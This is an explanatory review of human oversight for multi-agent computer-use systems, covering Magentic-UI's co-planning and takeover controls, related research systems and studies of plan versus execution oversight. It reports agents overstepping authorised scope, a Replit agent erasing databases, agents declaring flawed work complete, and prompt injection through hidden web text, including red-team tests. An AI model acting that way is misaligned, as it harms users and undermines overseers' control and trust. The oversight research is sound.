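# Human-in-the-loop oversight of multi-agent computer-use systems: design patterns and open problems

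## What are these systems, and what is the human overseer for?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that takes a goal stated in ordinary language and carries it out by operating software as a person would, by clicking, typing, browsing, handling files and running code. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues) gives the example of a phone user who tells an agent to propose meeting dates by email, which it does through simulated touches on the screen. The survey excludes chatbots that only advise a person on what to do. The distinction matters for safety because a chatbot's mistake is usually text that somebody can ignore. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money.

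Designers therefore often keep a human in the loop, a person who can inspect, approve, redirect or stop the agents during a task. Even when the interface gives that person the chance to catch problems, whether they do depends a good deal on how the agents work.

### How the agents work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of buying tickets to local museums. The agent opens a browser, and the software around it sends a screenshot to an AI model. The model produces reasoning (the calendar shows Saturday, but the user wants Sunday) and then a single action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. A program carries out the click and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model issues an action that means "finished".

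The individual actions are very simple. In a spreadsheet example from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), an agent fills in a missing total by clicking at coordinates (210, 237), typing 200 and pressing Enter. That agent works only from an image of the screen and can't access the document's text. Other agents also read a page's underlying structure, or skip the screen and run commands. Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off between using the screen and running commands. Clicks and keystrokes work on almost any program, but they depend on hitting the right spot at the right moment, and after a short delay the agent may click on a screen that has already changed. One command can replace dozens of clicks and leaves a clearer log, but a mistake in it has wider effects.

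They also write the arrangement as a formula, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step *t* the agent picks an action *a*, given its memory of the task (*h*), what it currently observes (*o*), the user's goal (*g*) and the constraints on how to reach it (*c*). The user supplies *g* and *c*, but almost anyone can contribute to *o*, because it includes the contents of the web pages the agent visits.

Many products are multi-agent systems, in which agents with different tools or roles work on one task. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, makes the plan, assigns its steps and tracks progress. For the museum trip, an orchestrator might have one agent browse for museums that open on Sunday, a second run code to compare prices for a family of four, and a third file the confirmation. After each report, the orchestrator compares the result with the plan, then moves on, repeats the step or rewrites the plan.

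Under this division of labour, each agent passes on a short account of its work, and the orchestrator builds on that account. If the browsing agent misreads a price, the next agent receives the wrong number with no sign that it came from a blurry part of a screenshot. A person who follows only the orchestrator's messages also sees the number without the screenshot.

### How capable they are in late 2026

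The best agents now rarely fail on short, well-defined jobs. A survey by Sager and colleagues of papers from 2018 to 2024 put agents' success at roughly a sixth of the human rate. By August 2026, the top system on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Artificial Analysis found its test of 52 jobs in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint too easy to rank the leading models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

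Agents are less reliable on long jobs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, with about 27 weighted checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model, at roughly 40 minutes per task, on the subset of tasks that run without internet access. Full completion counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The highest full-completion score on the leaderboard maintained by the software vendor Steel.dev is 32.0%, by the model Muse Spark 1.3. Step budgets and grading differ between runs, so small differences in rank mean little, but these variations are far too small to explain the gap between the two measures.

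Some of that gap arises because small failure rates compound over many checkpoints. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 96% of the time, independently, would finish only about a third of its tasks without a fault. Real failures cluster; if they were independent, the partial scores would be higher than they are. The typical result of a long task is mostly right but has an error somewhere, which is awkward for an overseer.

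The agent also does not reliably flag the fault. Among the attempts that Artificial Analysis examined, 400 finished but lost points, and in 349 of these the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The prompt had told the models to finish once they believed the work was complete, so they had misjudged the work rather than ignored the instruction. A person who relied on the closing message would have learned of a problem in about one in eight of these attempts.

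### What an overseer might catch

Four kinds of trouble call for different sorts of attention.

Execution errors are failures to carry out a task that the agent has understood correctly, such as booking tickets for the wrong day or putting a total in the wrong cell. The best models now seldom make these errors by mishandling the mouse. Artificial Analysis found that five of the seven models it audited lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, while misread screens accounted for between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. The typical error is therefore a wrong value entered in the normal way, which someone watching the cursor would notice only by reading the source themselves.

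An agent that misreads the user's intentions does the wrong task, even if it does that task well. A request for "tickets to local museums" doesn't specify how far away counts as local, whether a resale site is acceptable, or whether the user would rather go in the morning. The agent has to fill in these details. When it does so badly, nothing on the screen looks wrong, because the error is a mismatch between what the screen shows and what the user had in mind.

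Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. An agent told to find ticket prices might buy the tickets, or sign the family up for an annual membership because it works out cheaper. Overreach was common in at least some tests until recently. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks and recorded whether they went outside the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the commercial product, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. On a second test, of computer-use tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) likewise describes a model much less likely than its recent predecessors to overstep its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. These are large improvements in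 a few months, but overseers will find it harder to stay alert for overreach when it happens once in several hundred ordinary tasks than when it happens every day.

Prompt injection is text hidden in a web page, file or message that is intended to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. An attacker might use white type on a ticket site to tell any visiting agent to enter the user's card details into a different form. Agents are vulnerable because software environments are what Chen and colleagues call "mixed-trust by default", meaning that the user's wishes, harmless page content and an attacker's text can all reach the model in one stream. Models have become harder to fool, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 resists injection better than Opus 5 did. But attackers can keep trying new wordings, and the person watching may be unable to see the hostile text.

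In terms of the formula, an execution error usually begins with a misreading of *o*, a misread intention is a wrong *g*, overreach breaks *c*, and prompt injection introduces a new *g* through *o*. All four can produce the same visible result, such as a €90 charge for a museum nobody wanted to visit. Chen and colleagues insist on separating the place where a failure shows from the place where its cause entered. This matters to an overseer because checking the date on the ticket catches a misread calendar but does not reveal that the agent should not have paid at all.

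### What only the person can supply

A machine might take over the work of catching errors. An automated reviewer, a second AI model that decides whether a proposed action may run, can check the date on a ticket against the date in the request without the lapses that boredom causes in people. If catching errors were the human overseer's only purpose, better models would gradually make the job unnecessary.

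No matter how capable agents become, they cannot work out some things unless somebody tells them. One is what the user prefers, including preferences the user forms only on seeing the options. In their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct result was often subjective and shifted while the agent worked. They therefore expect human review to stay important even as models improve.

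The human is also needed for authorisation. An agent may be able to pay because the browser has a saved card and an open session with the bank, but whether it is allowed to pay depends on the user's consent, which it cannot obtain by getting better at reading screens. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between the action a model selects and the authority the system uses to carry it out. A click that looks harmless can confirm a destructive operation if the account has the rights to perform it.

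The user also has local knowledge that is not on the screen, for example that a grandmother in the party cannot manage stairs, or that the museum's website has been wrong about its winter hours before. The user may not think to mention this until a plan conflicts with it.

### The four moments of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses interviews with software developers to identify four points at which a person can step in.

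The user can set limits before making a request, which is called "a priori control". The user decides which accounts, folders and sites the agent can reach, and may add standing rules that set a whole class of actions to "allow", "ask" or "never". A rule that no agent may pay without asking guards against both overreach and injected instructions, even while the user is asleep. But because such rules are written without knowledge of the particular case, a rule strict enough to be safe will sometimes stop an errand the user wanted done.

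Co-planning comes next. The user and the system edit and agree on a plan before anything runs. In the museum case, the user might remove the resale sites and insist on the museums' own pages. A misread intention is easiest to correct at this point because the agents have not spent any money. But the plan cannot account for facts the agents have yet to discover, such as one museum being closed on Sunday.

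Monitoring takes place during the work. The person may watch a live view of the browser or answer approval prompts, each of which lets them allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. In a takeover, the person pauses the agents, acts directly in the program and then hands control back. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, supports all three. Monitoring is the only one of the four moments when somebody can see the actual amount of a particular payment and stop it. However, somebody has to be present, and GPT-6 Astra takes around 40 minutes on each OSWorld 2.0 task.

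Review afterwards relies on the trace, the record of an agent's plan, actions, reasoning and screenshots. In principle, the reviewer can see everything that happened and choose when to look. This works for a table of prices, which the user can still correct, but if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, the review can only establish what went wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that erased databases, a loss that reviewing the trace afterwards could not have prevented.

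All four moments depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that a user can correct an error only after finding it and working out what it is. For example, a pause button doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed a reason to press it.

### Two older findings about people who supervise machines

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rare and difficult cases to the operator. Handling those cases takes practised skill and an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing, but people acquire both by running the plant, which is now automated. Bainbridge also cited laboratory evidence that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens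 for much more than half an hour. Her argument about skill applies to some computer tasks more than others. People won't forget how to buy a museum ticket, but an accountant whose agents do all the reconciliations may well become worse at spotting a wrong one.

The other finding comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as worse than either alone. Working together tended to help when people were stronger than the AI and to hurt when the AI was stronger. The harm is what one would expect if people often cannot tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, and so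 reject some that are right and accept some that are wrong. Researchers call the second error overreliance.

In most of those experiments, people made a judgement with advice from an AI system, and few of the experiments resembled an agent working in a browser. They also measured accuracy, not whether a user consented to a purchase. The accuracy results are a problem for human oversight because, as agents improve, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person's judgement made the answer worse.

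## How is a person made part of a team of agents?

When agents work in steps, a person can do more than accept or overrule their advice. The person can help write the plan, carry out one of the steps, or answer a question partway through, and none of these requires being a better judge of the finished answer than the agents are. Magentic-UI, an open-source research system from Microsoft, combines all three. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes the system's control loop and many of the prompts behind it, so readers can trace when the software involves a person and when it continues without one.

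### From request to answer

Magentic-UI's orchestrator directs three other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs short programs, and FileSurfer finds and reads files. Developers can add agents that connect to outside tools.

When a request comes in, the orchestrator first decides whether it is clear enough to act on. "Book a flight" is not, so the user gets a question back. Once the request is clear, the orchestrator writes a plan in a fixed format:

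PlanStep = (agent, title, details)

Plan = [PlanStep₁, PlanStep₂, …, PlanStepₙ]

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer use from the preprint site arXiv. The two-step plan assigns WebSurfer to search the site by keyword and collect each paper's details, and then assigns Coder to turn those details into a file with columns for title, authors, date, abstract and link.

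The user sees this plan in an editor and can reword, add, delete or reorder steps, or type a comment and let the orchestrator revise the plan. For example, a user who cares only about the past month can add that to the details of WebSurfer's step. The orchestrator then produces an updated plan for the user to review, and this repeats until the user accepts. The agents don't begin the task before then.

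The plan consists of ordinary sentences because the user and the orchestrator work from the same text. This format has no branches or parallel steps. A computer program could express much more, but few users could check it. The plans also tend to be short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, so each step involves a lot of work.

After the user accepts, the orchestrator keeps a counter *i* for the current step and repeats a cycle:

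1. It writes a progress record with three judgements: whether the plan needs changing, whether step *i* is complete, and which agent should do what next.
2. If the plan needs changing, it drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it.
3. If the plan still holds and step *i* is complete, it moves on to step *i* + 1, or writes the final answer if no steps remain.
4. Otherwise it sends the next instruction to the chosen agent and waits for a reply.

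In the example, the orchestrator first tells WebSurfer to search. WebSurfer clicks and types through several pages, then returns a list of its actions and a screenshot of the last page. The orchestrator decides that the search is complete, moves to step 2 and passes the paper details to Coder. Coder writes and runs a program, and if it fails, tries up to three times to fix it. On the next round no steps remain, so the user gets a summary and a file to download. If the site had been down, the orchestrator would have drafted a plan that used another source and waited for the user to agree.

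The user's approval of a new plan is a real checkpoint, but it happens only if the orchestrator detects that the old plan has failed. Failure is easy to detect on WebGames, a benchmark of 53 browser puzzles, because each puzzle displays a password once the agent has solved it. Magentic-UI replanned on 52.9% of these tasks, roughly the share that it failed. Collecting a list of papers produces no such signal. If WebSurfer finds only half of the month's papers, the orchestrator may well mark the step complete, and Coder will then make a file from the incomplete list. Four of the twelve people who later tried the system met a failure of this kind, when WebSurfer gathered the results visible on the screen and did not scroll down for the rest.

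A user who accepts the plan is also agreeing to only a summary of the work, which leaves out some of what the agents will do. WebSurfer can take many actions within one step and change its approach without going back to the orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more in a step than its description called for.

### The user as one more agent

The central design choice in Magentic-UI is to treat the user as a member of the team. An agent called UserProxy represents the user, and the orchestrator can assign it a step just as it would assign one to Coder. Whatever the user types comes back into the loop as UserProxy's reply.

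The orchestrator uses each agent's plain-language description to decide who should act. According to UserProxy's description, the person shares WebSurfer's browser but cannot write or run code. They can clarify the request, help when the agents are stuck, and get past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The designers also added an instruction to try the other agents before asking the person for help.

With this arrangement, a developer who wants the agents to ask more questions can rewrite a paragraph of English instead of redesigning the loop. Choosing the wording is harder, and Mozannar and colleagues arrived at theirs by trying the system out informally. They contrast this with research on classifiers that pass difficult cases to a person, where developers can compare the model's answer and the person's answer with the correct one to learn when passing the case on would have helped. Nobody has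 a comparable set of correct answers for when to interrupt someone.

Calling the user an agent also hides a difference in authority. Coder can't reject a plan; only the user decides whether to accept one and whether to approve an action that might be irreversible. UserProxy's description instead presents the person as a source of help that the orchestrator tries last. An orchestrator following that description will ask the user for help when it detects that it is stuck, but not when it has made a mistake it hasn't detected, as most of the agents that lost points in Artificial Analysis' office tests had.

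### Pausing, taking over and saving a plan

Users can interrupt without waiting for the orchestrator to call on them, either by pressing a pause button or by clicking inside the live browser view, which gives them control immediately. Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee booking a shuttle to work. During planning, the employee supplies the correct booking link and the pick-up point. While WebSurfer is working, the employee interrupts and clicks on a different seat, which is easier than describing it. Later, the system asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking.

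After a takeover, the agents need information about what has changed. Magentic-UI displays a reminder for the user to provide it, but if the user forgets, the agents have to infer the changes from the page. Takeover also gives the user only limited privacy. A card number entered during a takeover doesn't go through the chat, but Magentic-UI sends screenshots of its browser, including whatever the user has entered on the page, to the company that runs the AI model.

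Once the shuttle is booked, the employee can save the routine. The system gives an AI model the full session record, including the user's messages, and asks it for the most direct plan for repeating the task. Corrections the employee made during the session can thus become steps in the saved plan. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* estimates that recalling a saved plan can be around three times as fast as generating a new one. The user can inspect and edit a saved plan before running it. People may read a familiar plan less carefully than a new one, but the user study could not test this because it left out saved plans.

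### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

Some of Magentic-UI's protections do not depend on anyone paying attention. The browser and the code each run in a Docker container, an isolated environment that can reach nothing else on the computer except folders the user shares with it. The browser starts without the user's passwords or logged-in accounts. The user can also set an allow-list of websites. Before visiting a site that isn't on the list, WebSurfer must show the user the address, the page title and the reason for the visit, and get permission.

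Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 hostile scenarios they designed, which included direct requests to do something risky, deceptive web pages and prompt injections. None of the attacks worked against the standard configuration. When the researchers switched the protections off, the deceptive pages still failed to fool the model, GPT-4o, but prompt injections made it take seriously harmful actions.

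The test is small, and the people who built the defences also devised the attacks. The clean score also depends on the user more than it first appears. In 15 of the 24 scenarios, the agents drew up a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. That counts as a success for the software, but the test did not measure how often an ordinary user would have pressed "accept". If the user did accept, the containers would still keep the approved action from reaching sensitive files or accounts.

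The backstop weakens as soon as the user takes over the browser and logs in to something, since the agents then share a live session. Mozannar and colleagues point out this risk for a user who is still logged in to Google from an earlier task. A browser with no logged-in accounts is safer, but agents can't use it for many of the errands people want help with. In the user study, two participants liked the convenience of a system that knew their passwords, while two others wanted to keep full control over sensitive data.

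### Does a person's help improve the results?

To measure how much a user's help is worth, Mozannar and colleagues had an AI model stand in for the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require browsing, reading files and running code, and have short answers that a program can check. People answer about 92% of GAIA questions correctly. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

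The researchers tried two simulated users. The stronger user ran on o4-mini, a more capable model than GPT-4o. The informed user ran on GPT-4o but had side information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. Both could comment on the agents' plan and respond to requests for help. If the agents finished without an answer, the simulated user gave one.

| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
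|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% (about 49) | none |
| With the stronger user | 42.6% (about 69) | 4.3% (about 7) |
| With the informed user | 51.9% (about 84) | 10% (about 16) |

Mozannar and colleagues take these figures as a sign that even light human feedback can improve performance. The informed user added about 35 correct answers, but the agents asked it for help on only about 16 questions, so at least 19 of the extra successes came some other way. Some may have come from its comments on the plan, and others from it giving the answer away. On 18% of the questions, or about 29, the informed user supplied the final answer itself, and the written plans it held usually contained that answer. The researchers had tuned its prompt to give only indirect guidance, yet it still revealed the answer in 6% of the cases where the agents produced a final answer. The published results do not separate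 these effects, so good advice might account for most of the gain or very little of it.

The stronger user's result may simply reflect its better model. In another experiment, Mozannar and colleagues ran the agents on o4-mini with no user, and the agents answered 42.5% of a different set of GAIA questions. The GPT-4o agents scored almost the same with o4-mini as their user, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. This suggests that a user who contributes only a better model adds little beyond what the agents would gain from running on that model.

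The two simulated users had no tools, so they could not take over the browser, and they spoke only when the system consulted them, so they never had to notice a problem themselves. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in at any time. But real people can also be away from the desk, bored or mistaken, and they seldom have a written solution to hand. The simulation leaves out both timely interruptions and lapses of attention, so it is hard to see why its results should be a bound in either direction. GAIA questions also have one correct answer and no side effects, so we cannot learn anything from the simulation about preferences or consent, which only a person can supply.

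### What twelve users made of it

Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. None had used it before, though half had tried some computer-use agent in the previous month. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetiser recipes from a website into an alphabetised file, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Afterwards they gave the system an average score of 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Nine agreed that the system was easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently, and eight complained that it was slow.

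Seven participants edited the plan before the agents started, usually to add a personal preference. Ten changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. One added an option that the agents ignored, and remarked that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Others took over the browser to correct mistakes, such as looking up prices for a Monday when the user had asked for a weekend day, or assuming that the user did not live in Washington State. Several participants took over because they wanted to make a choice themselves or look at something nearby that had caught their interest. A better model would make the corrections unnecessary, but users would still need a way to make their own choices.

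Four people asked for a way to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there. The request makes sense for people who don't watch all the time, because an error may be several steps old by the time they look, and pausing doesn't undo those steps.

The study shows that newcomers can operate the controls, but it provides less evidence on whether they use them to catch errors. One participant admitted to being lenient with the plans because it was unclear to them what the system could do, and some accepted finished results they had reason to doubt. The study had no comparison group and did not measure time saved.

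### Other ways to divide the work

Magentic-UI places an orchestrator between the person and most of the work. Researchers have also tried giving the person a veto over each action, assigning steps in advance, and letting both the person and the agents act at any time.

CowPilot, a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University, takes the veto approach with a single agent (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It highlights the button the agent intends to click, gives the reason, and goes ahead after five seconds unless the person objects. Magentic-UI, by contrast, will not start on a plan until the user accepts it. If the person takes over, CowPilot records their clicks and adds them to the agent's history, so the person doesn't have to explain what they changed.

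Three of the researchers tried it on 27 web tasks. With GPT-4o, the agent alone succeeded on 48%, people alone on 89%, and the two together on 95%. The gain over people alone is fewer than two tasks, and the users had built the system themselves. The saving in effort is more impressive. People took about ten steps per task alone and just over one with the agent, though this doesn't include the time they spent watching. The saving depends on a competent agent. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the person had to take nearly half of the steps, and the pair succeeded on 81% of tasks, less than people alone.

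Huq and colleagues observed that people often stepped in when the agent was repeating itself or had clicked on something obviously wrong, such as the "Customers" tab when it was looking for an order. These errors are easy to see, but a misread figure typed into the correct box looks like normal progress, and five seconds leaves little time to check it against its source.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, object to relying on interruption because a takeover button helps only a person who has kept track of where the agent went wrong. Their system is a document editor for scientists in which each step of a plan is assigned to either the user or the agent, and the user can change the assignment. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the user. The user can also run the plan one step at a time, correct the output (by removing irrelevant papers from a list, for example) and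 revise the remaining steps before continuing. This gives users something close to the rerun that Magentic-UI's participants asked for.

Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat window that ran on the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3, and nobody rated it lower than the chat window. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent about 34% of the session passively inspecting output with Cocoa, against 54% with the chat window. The chat window lacked both an editable plan and a way to divide steps between the person and the agent, so the experiment can't show which feature made the difference.

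People divided the steps with the agent differently as they gained experience. In the lab, most handed every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including close reading, experiments and decisions about strategy. Feng and colleagues measured how people steered the agent and how they felt about it, but not whether the finished work contained fewer errors.

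*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent work together without taking turns. They share a workspace, either can edit it or send a message at any moment, and the software notifies the other of changes. The researchers recruited 99 people for 150 sessions of planning trips, analysing data or writing the related-work section of a research paper. Users preferred the joint result to what an agent produced alone in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sessions. The researchers also built a version with strict turns and asked 20 professionals per task to compare the two on travel planning and data analysis. On both tasks, 70% preferred the version without turns.

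These sessions offer a rare check on simulated users. In a simulation with a limit of 30 steps, a GPT-4o agent delivered a finished travel plan 73.5% of the time. The same kind of agent delivered one in every session with a real person, because people kept the work going when it stalled. This is some evidence that simulations understate what people contribute, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

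Shao and colleagues also found communication failures in the records of 65% of the real sessions. Agents worked without telling the person what they were doing, or summarised their actions badly. In 40% of the sessions, agents lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier feedback or repeating a question. The harm to oversight is more serious than the inconvenience, because a person who shares a workspace with an agent can intervene at any time but often relies on the agent's messages to know that they should.

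### Magentic-UI in 2026

The models in all these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and MagenticLite has since succeeded Magentic-UI. The original version remains available on a separate branch of the code, according to the project's documentation, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes two small models that replace the large general one. MagenticBrain plans, writes code and delegates, and Fara1.5 operates the browser. Microsoft wants such agents to run on the user's own hardware, which would remove the need to send screenshots to an outside company.

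Users of MagenticLite can still watch the agents' reasoning, take over the browser and approve critical actions. Fara1.5, for example, pauses at a sign-in page and asks the person to step in. The developers have also adjusted when it pauses so that it no longer blocks useful work such as ordinary form-filling. The announcement mentions recent user studies as a reason for the new interface, but it reports results only on what the models can do, not on how well people supervise them.

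Planning has changed more than the other controls. Magentic-UI drafted a whole plan for the user to accept, while MagenticLite plans step by step, which makes it easier to recover from surprises. Microsoft Research does not mention the plan editor among the features it kept, although a current project page, Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, still lists co-planning. If agents plan each step only when they reach it, the user has less to approve in advance and must follow more of the work as it happens.

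## Is it better to oversee the plan or the execution?

Whether users lose anything from MagenticLite's move to step-by-step planning depends on how well people spot faults in a plan and whether they spot them better while watching the agents carry it out.

### The case for each

A misunderstanding is cheapest to correct in the plan, before the agents have spent any money. Approving a plan also lets the person leave while the agents work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that people use agents so that work can continue without them, and that having to watch every action removes most of this benefit. The paper therefore places human control before the agent acts, when the person specifies the task, and afterwards, when the person inspects the result.

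That leaves a gap while the agent is working, when some of its actions can't be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that checking afterwards is not enough when an agent emails outsiders, moves money or changes a live database and the remaining risk is unacceptable. Someone must be able to step in while such an agent is working.

Execution can also go wrong when the plan is sound. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) examined 717 runs in which an assistant had worked from a plan they rated as faultless. In 235 of them, about a third, the result was wrong. In nearly half of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail, and in almost as many it failed to produce a valid action. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and current models would fail far less often. But a wrong detail in the right place was also the typical error in Artificial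 Analysis' 2026 office tests. A plan can't show that error, because the agent writes the plan before it has read the detail.

### Do people recognise a bad plan?

The same 2025 experiment tested how well people judge plans. He et al. analysed results from 248 people recruited online, who each ran six simulated errands with the assistant. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan before the work began, some could check and change each action as it came up, some could do both, and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

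The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They considered a person's trust well placed if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Each range in the table covers two groups, one with control over the execution and one without.

| Errand | Original plan | Well-placed trust, fixed plan | Well-placed trust, editable plan | Average plan rating, before and after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
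| Exchange currency | flawed | 11–20% | 13–27% | 2.0, then 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 11–21% | 17–20% | 3.0, then 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 3–10% | 7–10% | 3.0, then 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | correct | 94–97% | 80–90% | 5.0, then 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | correct | 84–87% | 82–90% | 5.0, then 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 75–85% | 5.0, then 4.6–4.7 |

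Averaged over the six errands, people in all four groups were right to trust or distrust a plan 50% or 51% of the time. Half the original plans were correct, so a person who trusted them all without reading would have scored 50%. The group with no control trusted about 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones, so a plan's quality made almost no difference to whether they trusted it. People in a pilot study had also considered the errands with flawed plans riskier.

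The flaw in the currency plan was hard to see. The plan put two exchanges into a single step, and the software turned each step into exactly one action, so the second exchange never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a participant who had forgotten it would have seen a plan that mentioned everything in the request. The other flawed plans had more ordinary faults, yet participants distrusted them no more often than the currency plan.

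Being able to edit plans did not make people better judges of them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They improved the currency plan a little but made all three correct plans worse. For the alarms, the share of correct results was 89–95% when people had to accept the plan and 75–82% when they could edit it. Such activity is weak evidence that people are paying attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, warns that even a long exchange with an agent may consist of automatic correction requests. One of He and colleagues' participants said they left most plans alone because "they looked fine", but admitted that a couple had clearly needed another look.

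Control over the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error no one could have found by reading the plan. Among people with a fixed plan, 6% ended up with a correct trip if they had to accept whatever the assistant did, and still only 23% if they could check each action.

The currency errand had the opposite result. People who could check the actions but not the plan never got it right, because the interface did not let them add a missing step once the work had begun. Between 10% and 13% of those who could edit the plan succeeded. Oversight of the execution is much weaker if a person who notices a gap in the plan halfway through cannot fill it.

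He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. This conclusion depends heavily on the Japan trip, the only task where checking the actions made a statistically significant difference to the share of correct results. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct with no involvement and 56% with involvement in both planning and execution, which is no clear difference. Involvement made the work more demanding and people less confident. Lower confidence would be useful if people directed their doubts at the faulty plans, but judging by the trust figures, they seem not to have.

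The model's age matters less for these findings than for the failure rates, because people were responding to well-organised text that covered most of what they had asked for, and newer models write such text even better. However, the participants were doing tasks for somebody else for a small bonus, and a person booking their own holiday would probably notice more problems.

### Fewer problems, or more problems stopped?

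*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested oversight on the live web instead of in a simulation. Its 48 participants supervised computer-use agents under four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work ("delegation structure") and how closely the person was involved while the work went on ("engagement level"). Most earlier research had examined single features, such as a pause button, which made it hard to compare whole strategies.

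The researchers kept apart two questions that a simple count of failures would merge. One is how often the agent does something problematic. The other is how often the user manages to correct a problematic action that has become visible. If *p* is the chance that a problem occurs and *s* is the chance that the user stops it, the share of errands in which a problem gets through is

p × (1 − s)

Suppose 20 errands in 100 produce a problem and users stop 40% of those problems, so 12 get through. Halving the problem rate *p* reduces that to 6, even if users still stop only 40%.

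In the experiment, problematic actions occurred less often under plan-based strategies, but users' success in stopping the remaining ones did not improve to the same degree. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them.

This result favors using plans, but it doesn't show that people found the faults in them. An agent that has to write down its steps and follow them might stray less often, even if the person approving the plan is careless. That would also explain how plans could help in this experiment even though He and colleagues found that people judged them poorly. The weak result for stopping could be explained by a change in the problems that users faced. If plans remove the problems that are easy to foresee, the rest may be harder to notice, and users could watch just as carefully as before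 without stopping a larger share.

No strategy came out best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on the context. Participants' accounts of their own interventions are more useful to a designer. People needed an available control, but they also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a particular moment called for their judgement. On a museum's website, for example, a button marked "Continue" might accept an annual membership along with the tickets. A user who can see the page and pause the agent may still let it click, because the page looks like the previous four.

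Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore reject the idea that more human involvement always improves oversight. They recommend arranging supervision so that the decisive moments stand out early enough for the user to act.

### What people miss while they watch

Some websites are deliberately designed to make those moments hard to notice. Designers call interfaces "dark patterns" when they steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, for instance with a pre-ticked box or a cost that appears only at the end. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one such trick, and compared how agents and people handled them.

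Six agents first ran alone. They avoided many of the tricks, but mostly by luck. For example, they picked the first or cheapest item and so never responded to a countdown clock. No agent's stated reasoning mentioned a trick in more than six of the 16 tasks. Noticing a trick did not always help. An agent running on Claude 3.7 saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to touch it.

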